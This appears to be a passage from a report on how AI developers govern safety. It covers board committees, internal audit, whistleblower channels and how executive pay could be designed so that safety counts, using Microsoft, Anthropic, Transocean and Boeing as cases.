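At the larger companies, AI safety is usually one of many subjects that a board committee handles. According to Microsoft's responsible AI reports, oversight belongs to the board's Environmental, Social and Public Policy Committee. Meta has an Audit and Risk Oversight Committee. In 2024 Alphabet's board opposed a shareholder proposal to write AI into the charter of its audit committee, and the proposal failed. None of these arrangements gives a named committee a publicly stated power to stop a model. Some of them should change soon, because Meta and Alphabet, though not Microsoft, have committed to board oversight in the White House Accord, either directly or through a subsidiary.

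Who controls the shareholder votes matters as much as what a committee is called. Mark Zuckerberg controls Meta, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* notes that SpaceX's listing in June 2026 concentrated power with Elon Musk. The article also reports that Meta pushed back for years against shareholders who raised concerns about children's safety, then agreed in August to pay up to $18 billion to resolve them. Directors whom one person can replace may still give good advice, but they would need some courage to block a launch that person wants.

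### The case for internal audit

Internal auditors can read logs and interview staff every week, which even a skilled board committee can't do. Schuett argues that AI developers need them because they could find risk practices that don't work, give the board a more accurate picture of the risk, and serve as a contact for whistleblowers.

The second reason applies most directly to OpenAI's old board. An auditor who compared the joint safety board's records with the list of launches would have found the missing approvals in an afternoon, without relying on someone to mention them to a director in a hallway.

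Schuett acknowledges that internal audit has limits. Audits add friction, which matters to a company racing its competitors. Senior managers can capture the auditors, for example by influencing their careers. The benefits also depend on whether the auditors can recognise a practice that doesn't work. Schuett cites studies from other industries that link internal audit to stronger controls, less fraud and better financial results, but this may be because well-run companies are more likely to have good auditors. There is no comparable evidence yet from AI developers.

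*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes three levels at which auditors could work. At the model level, they check whether tests of dangerous abilities are valid and whether filters block harmful answers. At the system level, they examine the model's surroundings, such as who can access it before release, whether the logs are complete and how well the company guards against theft. At the governance level, they examine who makes decisions, who can override them and whether warnings reach senior management.

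Model-level audits examine the danger most directly, but they are the most expensive, delay releases the most and go out of date fastest, because users keep finding new ways around the safeguards. Governance audits are cheap, and they stay valid longer because companies change their decision rules less often than their models, though Anthropic, which revises its policy often, may be an exception. A new audit team would do well to start with governance and systems and leave most model testing to the specialists who already do it.

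Gomez and colleagues favour staffing internal audit with a chief audit executive inside the company who brings in outside specialists. A fully internal team keeps secrets better but may lack independence, while a fully outsourced one has the opposite problem. The chief audit executive proposes a plan of audits for the coming months and the board approves it, so management doesn't choose what the auditors look at.

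An annual audit is too slow on its own. The paper cites an estimate that major models come out about every 110 days, which means that a yearly audit could miss three releases in a row. Different subjects can have different schedules:

| Subject | Reasonable frequency | Who does it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Decision rights, overrides and escalation | Yearly, and after any policy change | In-house auditors |
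| Approval records for each release | Quarterly | In-house auditors |
| Filters, logs and access to unreleased models | Continuous automated checks, with a quarterly review | In-house auditors and security specialists |
| Quality of dangerous-capability tests | Before major releases | Outside specialists |

The frequencies here are a suggestion, and a company with few releases could use lower ones. Auditors also need interviews, incident records and sometimes access to the systems themselves. This creates a security risk, since a stolen audit file could reveal where the defences are weak. The paper's options include giving auditors different levels of access, letting them see the most sensitive material only in a secure room, and ending their access when the audit is over.

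### Whether auditors have the technical skill

An auditor trained to check finances and IT security can't tell whether a model could help someone make a weapon, which is a serious problem for model-level audits. There are few specialists, and most of them work for the developers or for testing firms that depend on them. An auditor who doesn't understand a test may approve it because the paperwork is in order.

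But much of what goes wrong is easier to understand. Gomez and colleagues find that ordinary skills in auditing computer systems transfer well to the system level, and that governance audits need few special tools. For example, an auditor with no knowledge of biology could have found Anthropic's failure to filter its vendors' traffic by getting a list of the routes to the models and asking for proof that the filter was running on each one. Bank auditors do similar checks on payment systems.

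The same auditor could pick five recent releases and trace each tester's written doubts through to the final decision. If the doubts about two of the releases never got that far, the board would have learned something important without anyone judging whether the doubts were correct. For the remaining questions, such as whether Thursday's scripts fairly represented a patient attacker, he should hire a biologist and tell the committee what he couldn't assess himself.

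### When an employee reports a breach

Suppose the tester works at Anthropic and criticized a draft Risk Report in writing. The policy requires the company to send internal feedback to the chief executive and the safety officer with the report. After the report is approved, she learns that someone left her comments out of the file.

She can report this under her name or anonymously. According to AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, the company uses an outside service called NAVEX for anonymous reports. The service gives her a password so she can log in later and answer questions without revealing who she is. She sends her report to the alternative executive rather than the safety officer, who signed the approval. She doesn't know whether the safety officer ever saw her comments.

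If a complaint is about the safety officer, the board member who receives it need not be an independent director. When Sam McCandlish was the safety officer, the board's contact was Daniela Amodei, the company's president and the chief executive's sister. The rule also doesn't expressly keep the officer from seeing the complaint. It would be safer to send such complaints to a member of the safety and risk committee and expressly bar the officer from seeing them.

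Anthropic then has to investigate promptly, correct the problem if the report proves true and document what it found. The policy doesn't set a deadline or specify who investigates. The board receives a quarterly update on all reports of possible breaches, including those the company rejected. This is a strength because directors can notice a pattern of rejections that suit the company. But the board hears promptly only if the company decides a report is both true and a material safety risk. The people who approved the release may influence that decision, and in the meantime the model is already on the market. Any report about a pending or recent release should go to the committee's chair the same day, before anyone has decided whether it is true.

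The policy promises to protect her from retaliation. Anonymity may not help much if only three people worked on the test, because her managers can guess who wrote the report. They are unlikely to fire her, but they could leave her off the next project, and she would find it very hard to prove why. Internal auditors could check the pay, appraisals and assignments of known reporters for two years afterwards, which would catch some of this retaliation and discourage more. Anthropic has also promised not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns publicly.

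AIWI stresses that this policy covers only breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy. If the tester had found fraud, or a breach of the separate framework that Anthropic wrote for California's law, she might have needed another procedure. Anthropic lists two other channels for safety concerns: an emergency system for harmful uses of its services and a forum for suggesting improvements. These extra channels help as long as staff can tell which one to use.

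OpenAI set up an anonymous hotline for employees and contractors in 2024 and published its Raising Concerns Policy that October. The policy covers suspected breaches of law and of company rules generally, so employees don't first have to work out which law or rule the company has broken. Anthropic's policy is less broad but more specific about safety and about when the board is told. Most companies would do best with a single reporting channel and a rule that sends safety reports to the right people.

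OpenAI's record shows why staff may not use even a good channel. In May 2024, Vox reported that departing employees had risked losing their vested equity if they refused to sign agreements not to criticise the company. OpenAI apologised and released them from those terms. The next month Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher OpenAI had fired that spring, said in an interview that he had received a warning after he sent board members a memo about weak security, and that the company later cited the memo as a reason for firing him. OpenAI denied that it fired him for raising concerns. Whichever account is right, his former colleagues heard that he lost his job after writing to the board, and the dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026 will have reminded them of it.

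A written promise can't do much against that kind of memory. It would help more if the board told all staff, a few times a year, how many safety reports it had received, how long each took to handle and what changed as a result, leaving out anything that could identify the reporter. If a company has hundreds of testers and receives no reports for a year, it should suspect that its reporting channel is failing before it credits good management.

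## What senior managers at AI developers are paid for

Senior managers at the big AI developers get most of their wealth from company shares, and no developer appears to have disclosed a bonus or share award that depends on AI safety. Microsoft comes closest, because a small part of its executives' cash bonuses depends on cybersecurity. Under the published formulas, a manager therefore gains nothing by acting on a tester's warning.

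Listed American companies generally have to explain how they pay the chief executive, the finance chief and the three other best-paid executive officers. Microsoft's five in 2025 included its heads of sales and marketing but nobody whose main job was building AI models. A research head could have a safety target in her annual review without any outsider knowing. So even if a filing shows that a particular award has no safety condition, the company may still have safety targets elsewhere.

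### Anthropic

Anthropic paid its chief executive, Dario Amodei, $17.96 million in 2025. Financial Express breaks the package down from the company's prospectus:

| Part of the package | Value |
| --- | --- |
| Salary | $654,167 |
| Restricted stock units (shares he receives once he meets certain conditions) | $9.26 million |
| Options to buy shares at a fixed price | $4.03 million |
| Other, mostly personal security and a share buyback | $4.01 million |

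Daniela Amodei, the president, received the same salary and share awards, and her total pay was $16.41 million. Krishna Rao, the finance chief, received $720,250, nearly all of it salary, but he already had 14 million options from joining in 2024.

These parts add up to the whole of each package, so none of the three executives had an annual bonus in 2025 for a safety target to raise or lower.

The share awards don't seem to have a safety condition either. The 2025 stock units vest quarterly over about three years, as long as the executive stays, and they also required the registration statement for the company's stock market listing to take effect. The 2026 awards are larger, at about 2.9 million stock units and 1.4 million options for each Amodei. They also have a service condition, and their performance condition is again the listing, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic CEO's $18 Million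 Pay Was Mostly Stock And Options*. The company says its executives' equity is meant to retain its leaders and align their incentives with long-term shareholder value. The board may have considered safety when it set the size of the awards, though neither account mentions this.

Until November, the listing condition gave the executives a personal reason to avoid any safety pause long enough to delay the listing. The service condition neither encourages nor discourages a pause, since an executive who stays gets the same number of shares even if a model ships two weeks later than planned.

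The stock units that the company granted each Amodei in June 2025 were worth $9.26 million at the time and about $30.3 million at the end of the year. That gain of $21 million is more than either of them received in total pay for 2025, and far more than a safety bonus worth half their salary would have been.

Anthropic can recover executives' pay after a financial restatement. If one of its models helped someone make a weapon, that policy wouldn't apply unless the company also had to restate its accounts.

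Vas Narasimhan is the director best placed to change any of this. He chairs the compensation committee, as Financial Express reports, and sits on the board's safety and risk committee. If the safety and risk committee learned that management had released a model despite a tester's written doubts, he could raise it when the compensation committee set pay. It is unclear whether he will do so.

Anthropic's outside directors will receive $325,000 a year in stock, plus $100,000 in cash and $30,000 for chairing a committee. The trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, who have no stake in the company, get $400,000 each in cash, and their pay can't depend on the company's profits or actions. The trustees are probably the only people with a formal role in overseeing a release whose finances don't depend on how the release goes.

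### Microsoft's bonus for security

In April 2024 the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel, reported that Microsoft could have prevented a 2023 breach in which hackers linked to China read American officials' email. The panel also found the company's security culture inadequate. A month later, Microsoft promised to tie part of its senior leaders' pay to security.

Satya Nadella, the chief executive, also asked the board to reduce his cash bonus for the fiscal year ending that June. He received about $5.2 million, roughly half what the formula would have given him. His total pay still rose that year, to $79.1 million.

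Microsoft's *Notice of Annual Shareholders Meeting and Proxy Statement 2025* (2025) describes the permanent change, which came in fiscal 2025. Revenue and operating income determine 70% of Nadella's cash bonus. The independent directors determine the other 30% by judging him in three equally weighted categories, one of which is now security. For the other four executives, the directors' judgement determines half of the bonus, so security probably accounts for about a sixth of it if the three categories are equally weighted for them too.

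Microsoft's directors gave Nadella 140% for security, out of a possible 200%. It was the lowest of his three scores, but well above the 100% that pays the target amount. Security made up 10% of his $7.5 million target bonus, so it was worth $750,000 at target and $1.05 million at his score. A score of zero for security would have reduced his total pay that year, about $96.5 million, by about 1%.

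His main stock award had a target value of $50 million, and its formula includes no measure of security at all. It rewards growth in four kinds of revenue, and then adjusts the result for how Microsoft's shares have done against other large companies:

| What Nadella's 2025 pay rewarded | Weight | Worth at target |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Growth of Azure and other cloud services, including AI | 35% of stock award | $17.5 million |
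| Growth of other business cloud services | 35% of stock award | $17.5 million |
| Growth of consumer services | 15% of stock award | $7.5 million |
| Growth of Xbox content and services | 15% of stock award | $7.5 million |
| Revenue and operating income | 70% of cash bonus | $5.25 million |
| Security | 10% of cash bonus | $750,000 |

Xbox was therefore worth ten times as much to Nadella as security. His pay fell to $90.6 million in fiscal 2026. *Microsoft says Stripe’s Collison brings ‘deep expertise in technology’* (Constantin, 2026) attributes the fall to weaker Xbox revenue. If that is the main reason, a poor year for games cost him more than total failure on security could have. His cash bonus, which includes the security part, rose to $10.3 million, according to Rediff's *How Much Is Satya Nadella Paid?*.

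The Azure target matters more for AI. Azure revenue grew by 34.6% in fiscal 2025, below the target of 36.8%, so that part of the award paid out at about 86%. Executives can lose pay even when cloud and AI sales grow by a third, which gives them a clear reason not to hold back an AI service.

Outsiders can check the revenue figures, because Microsoft publishes the threshold, target and maximum for each, but it doesn't do this for security. The directors looked at indicators such as how well an executive reduced cyber risk and built a "security mindset culture", and in Nadella's case they also considered his self-evaluation. The 140% score may be fair, but shareholders can't tell why the directors chose it over a lower one.

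Security also differs from AI safety. Microsoft says the security work it credits to Nadella includes hardening its identity systems, isolating the systems that run its services, and assigning the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers to the problem. Some of this work helps with AI safety by making a dangerous model harder to steal. But a perfectly secured model could still give paying customers useful answers about biological weapons.

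The list of results that influenced the bonuses includes work on responsible AI. Nadella gets credit, under "culture", for promoting "responsible AI innovation and diffusion", and the company's president, Brad Smith, gets credit for supporting stronger responsible AI practices. Neither item has its own weight or score, and Nadella's is partly about spreading AI more widely.

Microsoft added security to its bonus plan for the fiscal year that began only about three months after the government review came out. A developer that wanted a similar category for AI safety could presumably add one in its next pay cycle, though it might not change anyone's decisions.

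### Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, SpaceX and OpenAI

Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive, made $10.9 million in 2025, including $8.8 million for personal security, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei made US$18 million in 2025*. The article puts his pay at $213.9 million if changes in the value of his unvested shares are included. Alphabet has long made part of his stock depend on how its shareholder returns compare with those of other large American companies, so caution over a model affects that part of his pay only if it affects the share price. Alphabet doesn't report the pay of Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind.

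Amazon's chief executive, Andrew Jassy, made $2.1 million in 2025. Most of his wealth from the job comes from a 2021 stock grant that vests over ten years. The grant has no performance targets, so it doesn't reward him for meeting a launch date, but he benefits when the share price rises.

Mark Zuckerberg takes a $1 salary from Meta and gets no bonus or new shares, so the company has no incentive pay to tie to a safety target. His existing stake matters far more to him than any bonus could. Meta's other executives get bonuses, but it is unclear whether AI safety affects the amounts.

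SpaceX, which owns xAI, paid Elon Musk $54,080 as chief executive in 2025, before its listing. It has also promised him restricted shares with extra voting power if the company's market value reaches $7.5 trillion and it puts a million people on Mars. Neither condition concerns how xAI's models behave, though a successful AI business would help SpaceX meet the first.

OpenAI is a private company and doesn't publish its executives' targets. Its safety staff may well have targets, and its research leaders, who have also been in charge of safety since July, may have them too.

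| Developer | What the main awards to top executives reward | Is AI safety a condition? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Staying at the company, and the listing | Apparently not for the three executives in the prospectus; unclear for other staff |
| Microsoft | Revenue growth and shareholder return | No separate target; security is 10% of the chief executive's cash bonus |
| Alphabet | Shareholder return and staying at the company | None disclosed |
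| Amazon | Staying at the company | None disclosed |
| Meta | Nothing for Zuckerberg, who gets no awards | Not for Zuckerberg; unclear for the others |
| SpaceX | Market value and a Mars settlement | Not for Musk's award; unclear for xAI's managers |
| OpenAI | Undisclosed | Unclear |

### AI targets at other companies

Some companies outside the AI industry include AI in their executives' pay plans, but mostly to encourage its use. Haggerty reports in *AI in Incentive Plans* that the pay consultancy Pearl Meyer reviewed about 2,500 proxy statements filed in 2026 and found 58 companies, or 2%, with AI in their executive incentives. Only 12% of those (about seven companies) had an explicit AI metric, while 60% included AI in a broader goal such as modernising the business and 28% considered it when judging an individual executive.

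Most of the 58 reward adopting AI or building the ability to use it, and a few also mention risk. One company's individual goals for an executive include setting guidelines for AI use and managing the risks, and a financial services firm has milestones for both AI deployment and AI governance. These goals concern a company's use of AI in its own business, so even those that mention risk wouldn't show a developer how to reward someone for delaying a dangerous model.

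Batish and Gordon's *AI as a Performance Metric* gives examples of AI goals in executive pay and the weight each carried, but doesn't say how many companies it covers. The chipmaker Qorvo based 20% of a long-term award on exploring and deploying AI tools. The networking equipment maker Juniper Networks based 10% of its annual bonus plan on winning "the AI opportunity", and the drug company Recursion based about 17% on leading an AI revolution in drug research. None of the examples rewards an executive for limiting the risks of AI.

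AI adoption targets have also started to replace social goals in pay plans. Ralph Lauren announced that it would replace its citizenship and sustainability measures with measures of its executives' AI literacy, and Haggerty describes an industrial company that replaced an environmental and social component with an AI adoption metric worth about 5%. A safety target would fit most naturally in the same part of a bonus plan, so a board that wants one may find an AI adoption target already there. Haggerty also warns that adoption targets can reward executives for rolling out tools that nobody really uses.

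### Safety officers' salaries and shares

In December 2025, OpenAI advertised for a head of preparedness at a salary of about $550,000 plus equity. It didn't publish the amount of equity, which at a fast-growing developer can easily be worth more than the salary. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's safety officer, isn't among the three executives whose pay the press reported from the prospectus, although The Straits Times reports that other co-founders also received large awards.

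A safety officer who owns shares in the developer can lose money from either a delayed release or an accident, because each can lower the share price. Suppose he has $4 million in shares that he can't sell yet. A two-week delay would lower the price by 1%, costing him $40,000, and an accident would halve it, costing him $2 million. If he thought only about his own money, he would favour the release whenever the chance of an accident was below 2%. He would therefore favour it at a 1% chance of an AI disaster, which most people would think is far too high.

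The calculation also leaves out harm that doesn't affect the share price. If nobody can trace an attack to the model, the executive loses no money, and if the attack comes five years later, he may already have sold his shares.

A short delay might not move the share price, and investors may value a reputation for care. At a private company the price changes mainly when somebody invests or the company buys back shares, so the pressure is probably strongest in the months before one of those events or before a listing.

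Kaplan has a much larger stake. He holds 242.4 million Anthropic shares, according to Mint's *Meet the five Anthropic co-founders*, so he loses about $242 million on paper for every dollar the share price falls. The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which would reduce his own part of that loss to about $48 million, but he presumably also wants the causes he supports to get more money. Dario Amodei, whose approval Anthropic requires alongside Kaplan's, holds 240.6 million shares. The two therefore have almost the same financial interest in a test result, even if they judge it differently.

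On the other hand, someone this rich can risk annoying his colleagues, because he doesn't need the job and losing a few million dollars wouldn't change how he lives. A tester with a mortgage and most of her savings in unvested shares is in a much weaker position, and she may be the one who has to write the awkward note.

Letting staff sell some of their shares makes it a little easier for a tester to object to a release, or to resign over one. The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month* reports that in 2025 Anthropic offered to buy up to 20% of the shares of anyone who had worked there for at least two years, with a limit of $2 million per person. The offer valued the company at $61.5 billion, but by the time Anthropic filed for its listing, estimates of its value went as high as $2 trillion. A tester who sold all she could in 2025 probably still has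 shares worth far more than her whole holding was before the sale.

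## Designing pay so that safety counts

A board can easily add a safety target to its bonus plan, but economic theory gives reasons to doubt that the target would change anyone's decisions, and companies that have tried this have had mostly discouraging results. Pay can still help, but a developer would probably gain more from cutting its rewards for speed and making managers forfeit shares after a proven breach than from adding a safety target.

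### A manager with two tasks

Suppose a research head has to get a model out on time and also make sure it is safe. Anyone can check the launch date. Her safety work is much harder to measure, because a careless release may do no harm and a careful one may still go wrong. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, worked out what happens when an employer pays for results in a job like this. In simplified notation, her pay is:

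w = a + b1·x1 + b2·x2

Here a is a fixed salary, x1 is her measured result on speed, and x2 is her measured result on safety. Each result equals the effort she puts into it plus random noise. The rates b1 and b2 are what she earns per unit of each result. How much her work tires her depends only on her total effort, so an hour of safety work tires her exactly as much as an hour spent on the launch.

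If b1 is higher than b2, she gains b1 − b2 for every hour she moves from safety to speed, with no downside for her, so she will end up spending no time on safety. She is willing to divide her time as the company wants only if the two rates are equal.

The company could raise b2 to match b1, but the noise in the safety measure makes that expensive. Most people dislike risky pay, so an employer has to pay them extra to accept it. In the model, the extra cost for the safety part is ½·r·b2²·σ2², where r is her dislike of risk and σ2² is the variance of the noise. If that variance is 100 times higher than for speed, the same rate costs 100 times as much in compensation for risk. If nobody can measure safety at all, b2 has to be zero, and b1 must then be zero too if the company wants any safety work.

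Suppose an employee likes her job enough to work 40 hours a week for a fixed salary, and spends 25 of those hours on the launch and 15 on safety because the company asks her to. The company then starts paying for speed. She now works 50 hours, all of them on the launch. If a model with no safety work behind it is worthless to the company, the company is paying more and getting nothing. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that when the unmeasured task, here safety, is essential in this way, the best contract of this form is a fixed salary, even for someone who doesn't mind risk.

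This all-or-nothing result assumes that the two kinds of work are perfect substitutes. Under a milder assumption, the best rate for speed is proportional to V1 − k·V2, where V1 and V2 are the values of an extra hour on speed and on safety, and k is how much safety time an extra launch hour displaces. If each launch hour displaces half an hour of safety work, and safety work is worth three times as much per hour, the best rate is proportional to 1 − 1.5, or −0.5. The company should then pay nothing for speed, or even penalise it. Real managers also care about safety for its own sake, so few would drop it entirely. But a strong enough reward for speed can still do more damage than a weak one.

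Holmstrom and Milgrom's other remedy is to split the job between two people. One takes the tasks that are easy to measure and gets strong incentives, while the other takes the rest for a nearly fixed salary. At an AI developer, the product head could get a launch bonus and the safety officer a flat salary. But the product head still sets the timetable and promises dates to customers, so the split only works if the safety officer can stop a launch in practice.

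### Targets that executives nearly always meet

Badawi and Bartlett (2024), in *ESG Overperformance?*, studied the pay disclosures that S&P 500 companies filed in the 2023 season. Of these companies, 315 (63%) linked some executive pay to environmental, social and governance (ESG) goals, which include worker safety. Among the 247 that disclosed how their executives did, 188 (76%) reported meeting or beating every ESG target, and six (2%) reported missing all of them. Companies did much worse on financial targets, with about 22% missing all of them and 44% meeting or beating them all.

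Badawi and Bartlett tested whether these companies met their targets because they were good at ESG. They found no link between meeting the targets and a company's scores from three rating agencies, either before or afterwards. Shareholders were also more likely to vote against executive pay at companies that met all their ESG targets, which wasn't true of financial targets. Badawi and Bartlett think weak oversight explains the pattern better than excellent performance does, although they concede that the agencies' scores may not measure ESG performance well.

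Worker safety was a partial exception. Of the 59 companies that missed at least one ESG target, more than a third missed one on worker safety, usually the rate of recordable injuries they report to the US workplace regulator, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). OSHA defines that rate, so managers have less room to choose a flattering version. AI safety has no equivalent yet, so a developer would have to write its own measure and would be tempted to choose a flattering one.

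The sums were also small. On average, ESG goals in annual bonuses could change a chief executive's yearly pay by 2.5%. Goals in long-term share awards could change it by 6.8%, but only 49 companies set ESG goals for those awards.

There is less evidence on whether linking pay to safety prevents accidents. Most research looks at executive pay more generally, and researchers writing in Claims Journal (2026) note that equity-based pay can affect safety policy, often for the worse. Caskey and Ozel studied companies under pressure to meet profit forecasts. Injury rates were 12% higher at companies that beat analysts' forecasts than at other employers, according to EHS Today's *Are Injuries Still the ‘Cost of Doing Business’ at Some Companies?*. The likely reason is that managers close to missing a forecast cut spending on training and oversight and push staff to produce more. The finding is only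 a correlation, but managers at an AI developer could also trim spending on safety testing for one quarter without anyone outside noticing.

*Rank-and-File Employee Stock Options and Workplace Safety* reports lower injury rates at companies that give options to ordinary employees, using a change in the accounting rules for options to separate cause from correlation. The options probably improve safety by keeping experienced people in their jobs and encouraging them to cooperate. That could help at an AI developer too, but its employees may be less motivated than factory workers to prevent harm, because a dangerous model mostly threatens strangers rather than themselves and their friends.

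An injury rate can also fall because people stop reporting injuries. If a whole team loses its bonus when one member reports a broken finger, that person may keep quiet. Fitzpatrick (2018), in *Tying Safety Performance to Incentive Pay Can Backfire*, describes an OSHA rule, prompted partly by incentive schemes like this, that took effect at the end of 2016 and bars employers from discouraging injury reports.

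### Transocean's best year for safety

On 20 April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 people. Nine of them worked for Transocean, which owned the rig. The company later told shareholders that 2010 had been its best year ever for safety by its own statistical measures. Barr (2011), in *Bonuses come first at Transocean*, called this the corporate public relations blunder of the year.

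Transocean calculated its figures correctly. Safety determined 25% of executives' target cash bonus. Half of that depended on the rate of recordable injuries, which was 0.74 per 200,000 hours worked, against a target of 0.73. The other half depended on a severity score, which gave each incident points based on how bad it could have been. An injury that needed medical treatment scored 3 points and a death scored 30.

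Even if each of the nine deaths counted separately, they contributed only 270 of the 7,133 points for incidents across the fleet that year, or less than 4%. One rig had a severity rate of 677.7, but the fleet's rate was 35.4, better than the target of 38.

The formula would have paid 115% of the target for safety. Because of the deaths, the board's pay committee cancelled the half that depended on injuries but paid the half that depended on severity at 134% of target. Executives therefore got about 67% of their safety target. They got nothing for cash flow or for the cost of new rigs, so the rest of their bonus under the plan came from installing new business software. For the chief executive, whose target bonus was about $900,000, the safety part was worth roughly $150,000.

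The committee had been harsher in the past. It paid no safety bonus in 2008, after two deaths, and cancelled the executives' entire bonus in 2009, after four. The Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, asked Transocean to explain the difference (Transocean, 2011). The executives eventually said they would give their safety bonuses to a fund for the victims' families (Dittrick, *Transocean executives to donate safety bonuses*).

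Transocean's measures combined many minor accidents with very few severe ones, so progress on the minor ones hid the disaster. An AI developer would make the same mistake if it rewarded managers for reducing the total number of harmful answers, because a model could give far fewer rude or slightly unwise replies and still give one person a working method for making a weapon. The board should decide in advance how a severe incident affects pay, because a committee that decides afterwards may, like Transocean's, decide differently each year.

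### Boeing after the 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Boeing added safety and quality measures to its annual bonus plan in 2021. Those measures were still in the plan when a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight on 5 January 2024.

*How Boeing's Proxy Describes Current-Year Compensation Changes* (The Advisors' Blog, 2024) quotes the company's response. Boeing raised the weight of operational results in its commercial aircraft business's bonus score from 25% to 60%, and limited them to safety and quality goals. Fortune (2024) reported that the new weight also applied to the division's staff. But one of the goals was to deliver 737 MAX aircraft built before 2023, so part of the "safety and quality" score rewarded deliveries.

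Boeing also attached a condition to its top executives' performance shares for 2024 to 2026. They would lose a quarter of the payout if the company finished two safety tasks a year late, and all of it if the tasks took any longer. The tasks were to survey employees about safety culture and to set limits for several aircraft programmes, including rules on when a plane needs a risk assessment before it moves along the production line. Executives had real control over both tasks, which made the condition fair, but could complete them without making any aircraft safer.

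The board then cut the executives' share awards for the year by about 22%, to match the fall in the share price since the accident. The chief executive's award dropped from $17 million to $13.25 million. The cut cost him far more than a poor safety score could have, and the board could make it quickly because it hadn't yet granted the shares.

The 60% weight lasted only a year. Boeing's *2026 Proxy Statement* (2026) describes a single score for the whole company in 2025, with 80% based on financial results and 20% on safety and "execution", which includes progress on new aircraft. Boeing's *2026 Investor Update* (2026) breaks down the final score of 131%:

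| Part of the 2025 bonus score | Points for meeting the target | Points awarded |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Free cash flow | 40 | 76 |
| Revenue | 20 | 40 |
| Core earnings per share | 20 | 0 |
| Safety and execution | 20 | 15 |

If the directors had given zero for safety and execution, executives would still have received 116% of their target bonus. The 15 points the directors gave for safety and execution were worth $450,000 to Kelly Ortberg, Boeing's chief executive, whose total target pay that year was $22 million.

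Boeing reports that it reduced rework across its aircraft programmes by 60%, so the lower weight doesn't prove that it lost interest in safety. But the bonus may have contributed little to that improvement. The US aviation regulator had capped production of the 737 MAX, and agreed to raise the cap in late 2025 after Boeing had kept its safety and quality indicators within agreed limits. The cap gave Boeing a much stronger incentive to improve quality than a 20% weight in a bonus plan could.

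### Why a safety bonus loses to the share price

A manager at an AI developer might have $100 million in shares and a $1 million bonus, 10% of which is based on safety. A delay that lowers the share price by 1% would cost her $1 million, ten times the $100,000 safety portion of her bonus. Even if the company based her entire bonus on safety, it would only match that loss.

Now suppose she would forfeit 20% of her shares, a loss of $20 million, if somebody proved that she had broken the safety rules to avoid the delay. If p is her chance of being caught, breaking the rules costs her p × $20 million on average, which is more than the $1 million cost of the delay whenever p is above 5%.

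The size of her holding doesn't affect this result. The chance of being caught has to exceed the percentage fall in the share price divided by the percentage of shares she would forfeit:

| Fall in share price from the delay | Chance needed if she forfeits 20% | Chance needed if she forfeits 50% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| 1% | 5% | 2% |
| 5% | 25% | 10% |

"Caught" here means that somebody finds the breach, proves it and persuades the board to act. If internal auditors examine one release in five and recognise a breach half the time, and the board acts on half of the breaches they prove, the overall chance is 5%. In this example, the expected forfeit would then only just cancel out the benefit of breaking the rules. Examining more releases would be cheaper than raising the forfeit, since each release should already have a decision record for the auditors to check.

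The calculation gives equal weight to her gains and losses. Many people would fear losing $20 million more than this implies, though a confident executive might assume she would never be caught. The calculation also covers only deliberate breaches. She shouldn't lose any shares for an honest mistake about an ambiguous test result, so the forfeit does nothing to improve her judgement.

### Five ways to change what managers are paid for

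| Instrument | What it rewards | How managers can game it | When it suits an AI developer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weighted target | A good score on chosen measures | Set easy targets; improve the score without improving safety | For routine work that auditors can count |
| Safety gate | Completing required steps | Do the steps badly; put pressure on whoever certifies them | For each release, if someone outside the launch certifies it |
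| Longer vesting | A company that is still valuable years later | Hedge the shares or borrow against them | For executives and research heads |
| Malus and clawback | Staying within the rules | Hide evidence; keep the rules vague | For proven breaches and concealed test results |
| Fixed pay | No particular outcome | Take it easy; delay too readily | For people who check other people's work |

A **safety gate** is a condition that managers must meet before they get any bonus. (Boeing's condition on performance shares was close to one.) The advantage of a gate over a weighted target is that managers can't make up for a safety failure with higher revenue. But if a team fails an annual gate in February, its members have no bonus left to lose until the following January. A developer should therefore set a separate gate for each release, and pay the launch bonus only if the required tests were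 complete and the right people had signed off.

Gates also put pressure on the person who certifies them. If 200 colleagues lose their launch bonus because the tester in the Thursday case asks for two more weeks, they will complain to her. The gate should check only that the steps happened in the right order, so that a delayed launch pays the same as an on-time one. Internal audit should certify that the order was followed.

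Longer vesting makes managers wait before they can sell their shares. If a delay causes a two-week dip in the share price, someone who can't sell for five years has little reason to care. Under Boeing's 2026 plan, a fifth of each executive's long-term award vests after three years, and executives must then hold those shares for another two. The company also bars executives from hedging or pledging their shares, since either would let them escape the wait. American companies that owe their chief executives more in pensions and deferred pay tend to have fewer workplace injuries. This suggests that deferral may help, although cautious companies may simply prefer to pay that way.

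Vesting doesn't address harm that never affects the share price. It should apply only to the people who decide on releases, because testers find it easier to object when they can sell some of their shares.

**Malus** cancels pay before a manager receives it, and **clawback** recovers pay afterward. Malus is much easier to use because the company still holds the shares. With clawback, the company may have to sue someone who has already paid tax on the money and spent it. For the 20% forfeit to be credible, a developer should keep at least 20% of each executive's holding unvested or in escrow.

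The wording of a clawback policy determines whether it covers safety. Anthropic's policy applies after a financial restatement. Boeing's goes much further, letting directors recover incentive pay from an executive who compromised product safety by breaking a law or company policy, or who negligently supervised someone else who did. This applies only if the breach seriously affected the company, its customers or the public, or could reasonably have been expected to. An AI developer could copy most of this. The part about the public matters most, because it covers harm that costs the company nothing, and the part about expected effects would let a board act after a near miss.

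Boeing's policy still leaves the decision to the directors, who "may" recover the money. Directors might be reluctant to punish a chief executive they chose and work with, so an AI developer could require its own directors to publish their reasons whenever an investigation proves a breach and they recover nothing.

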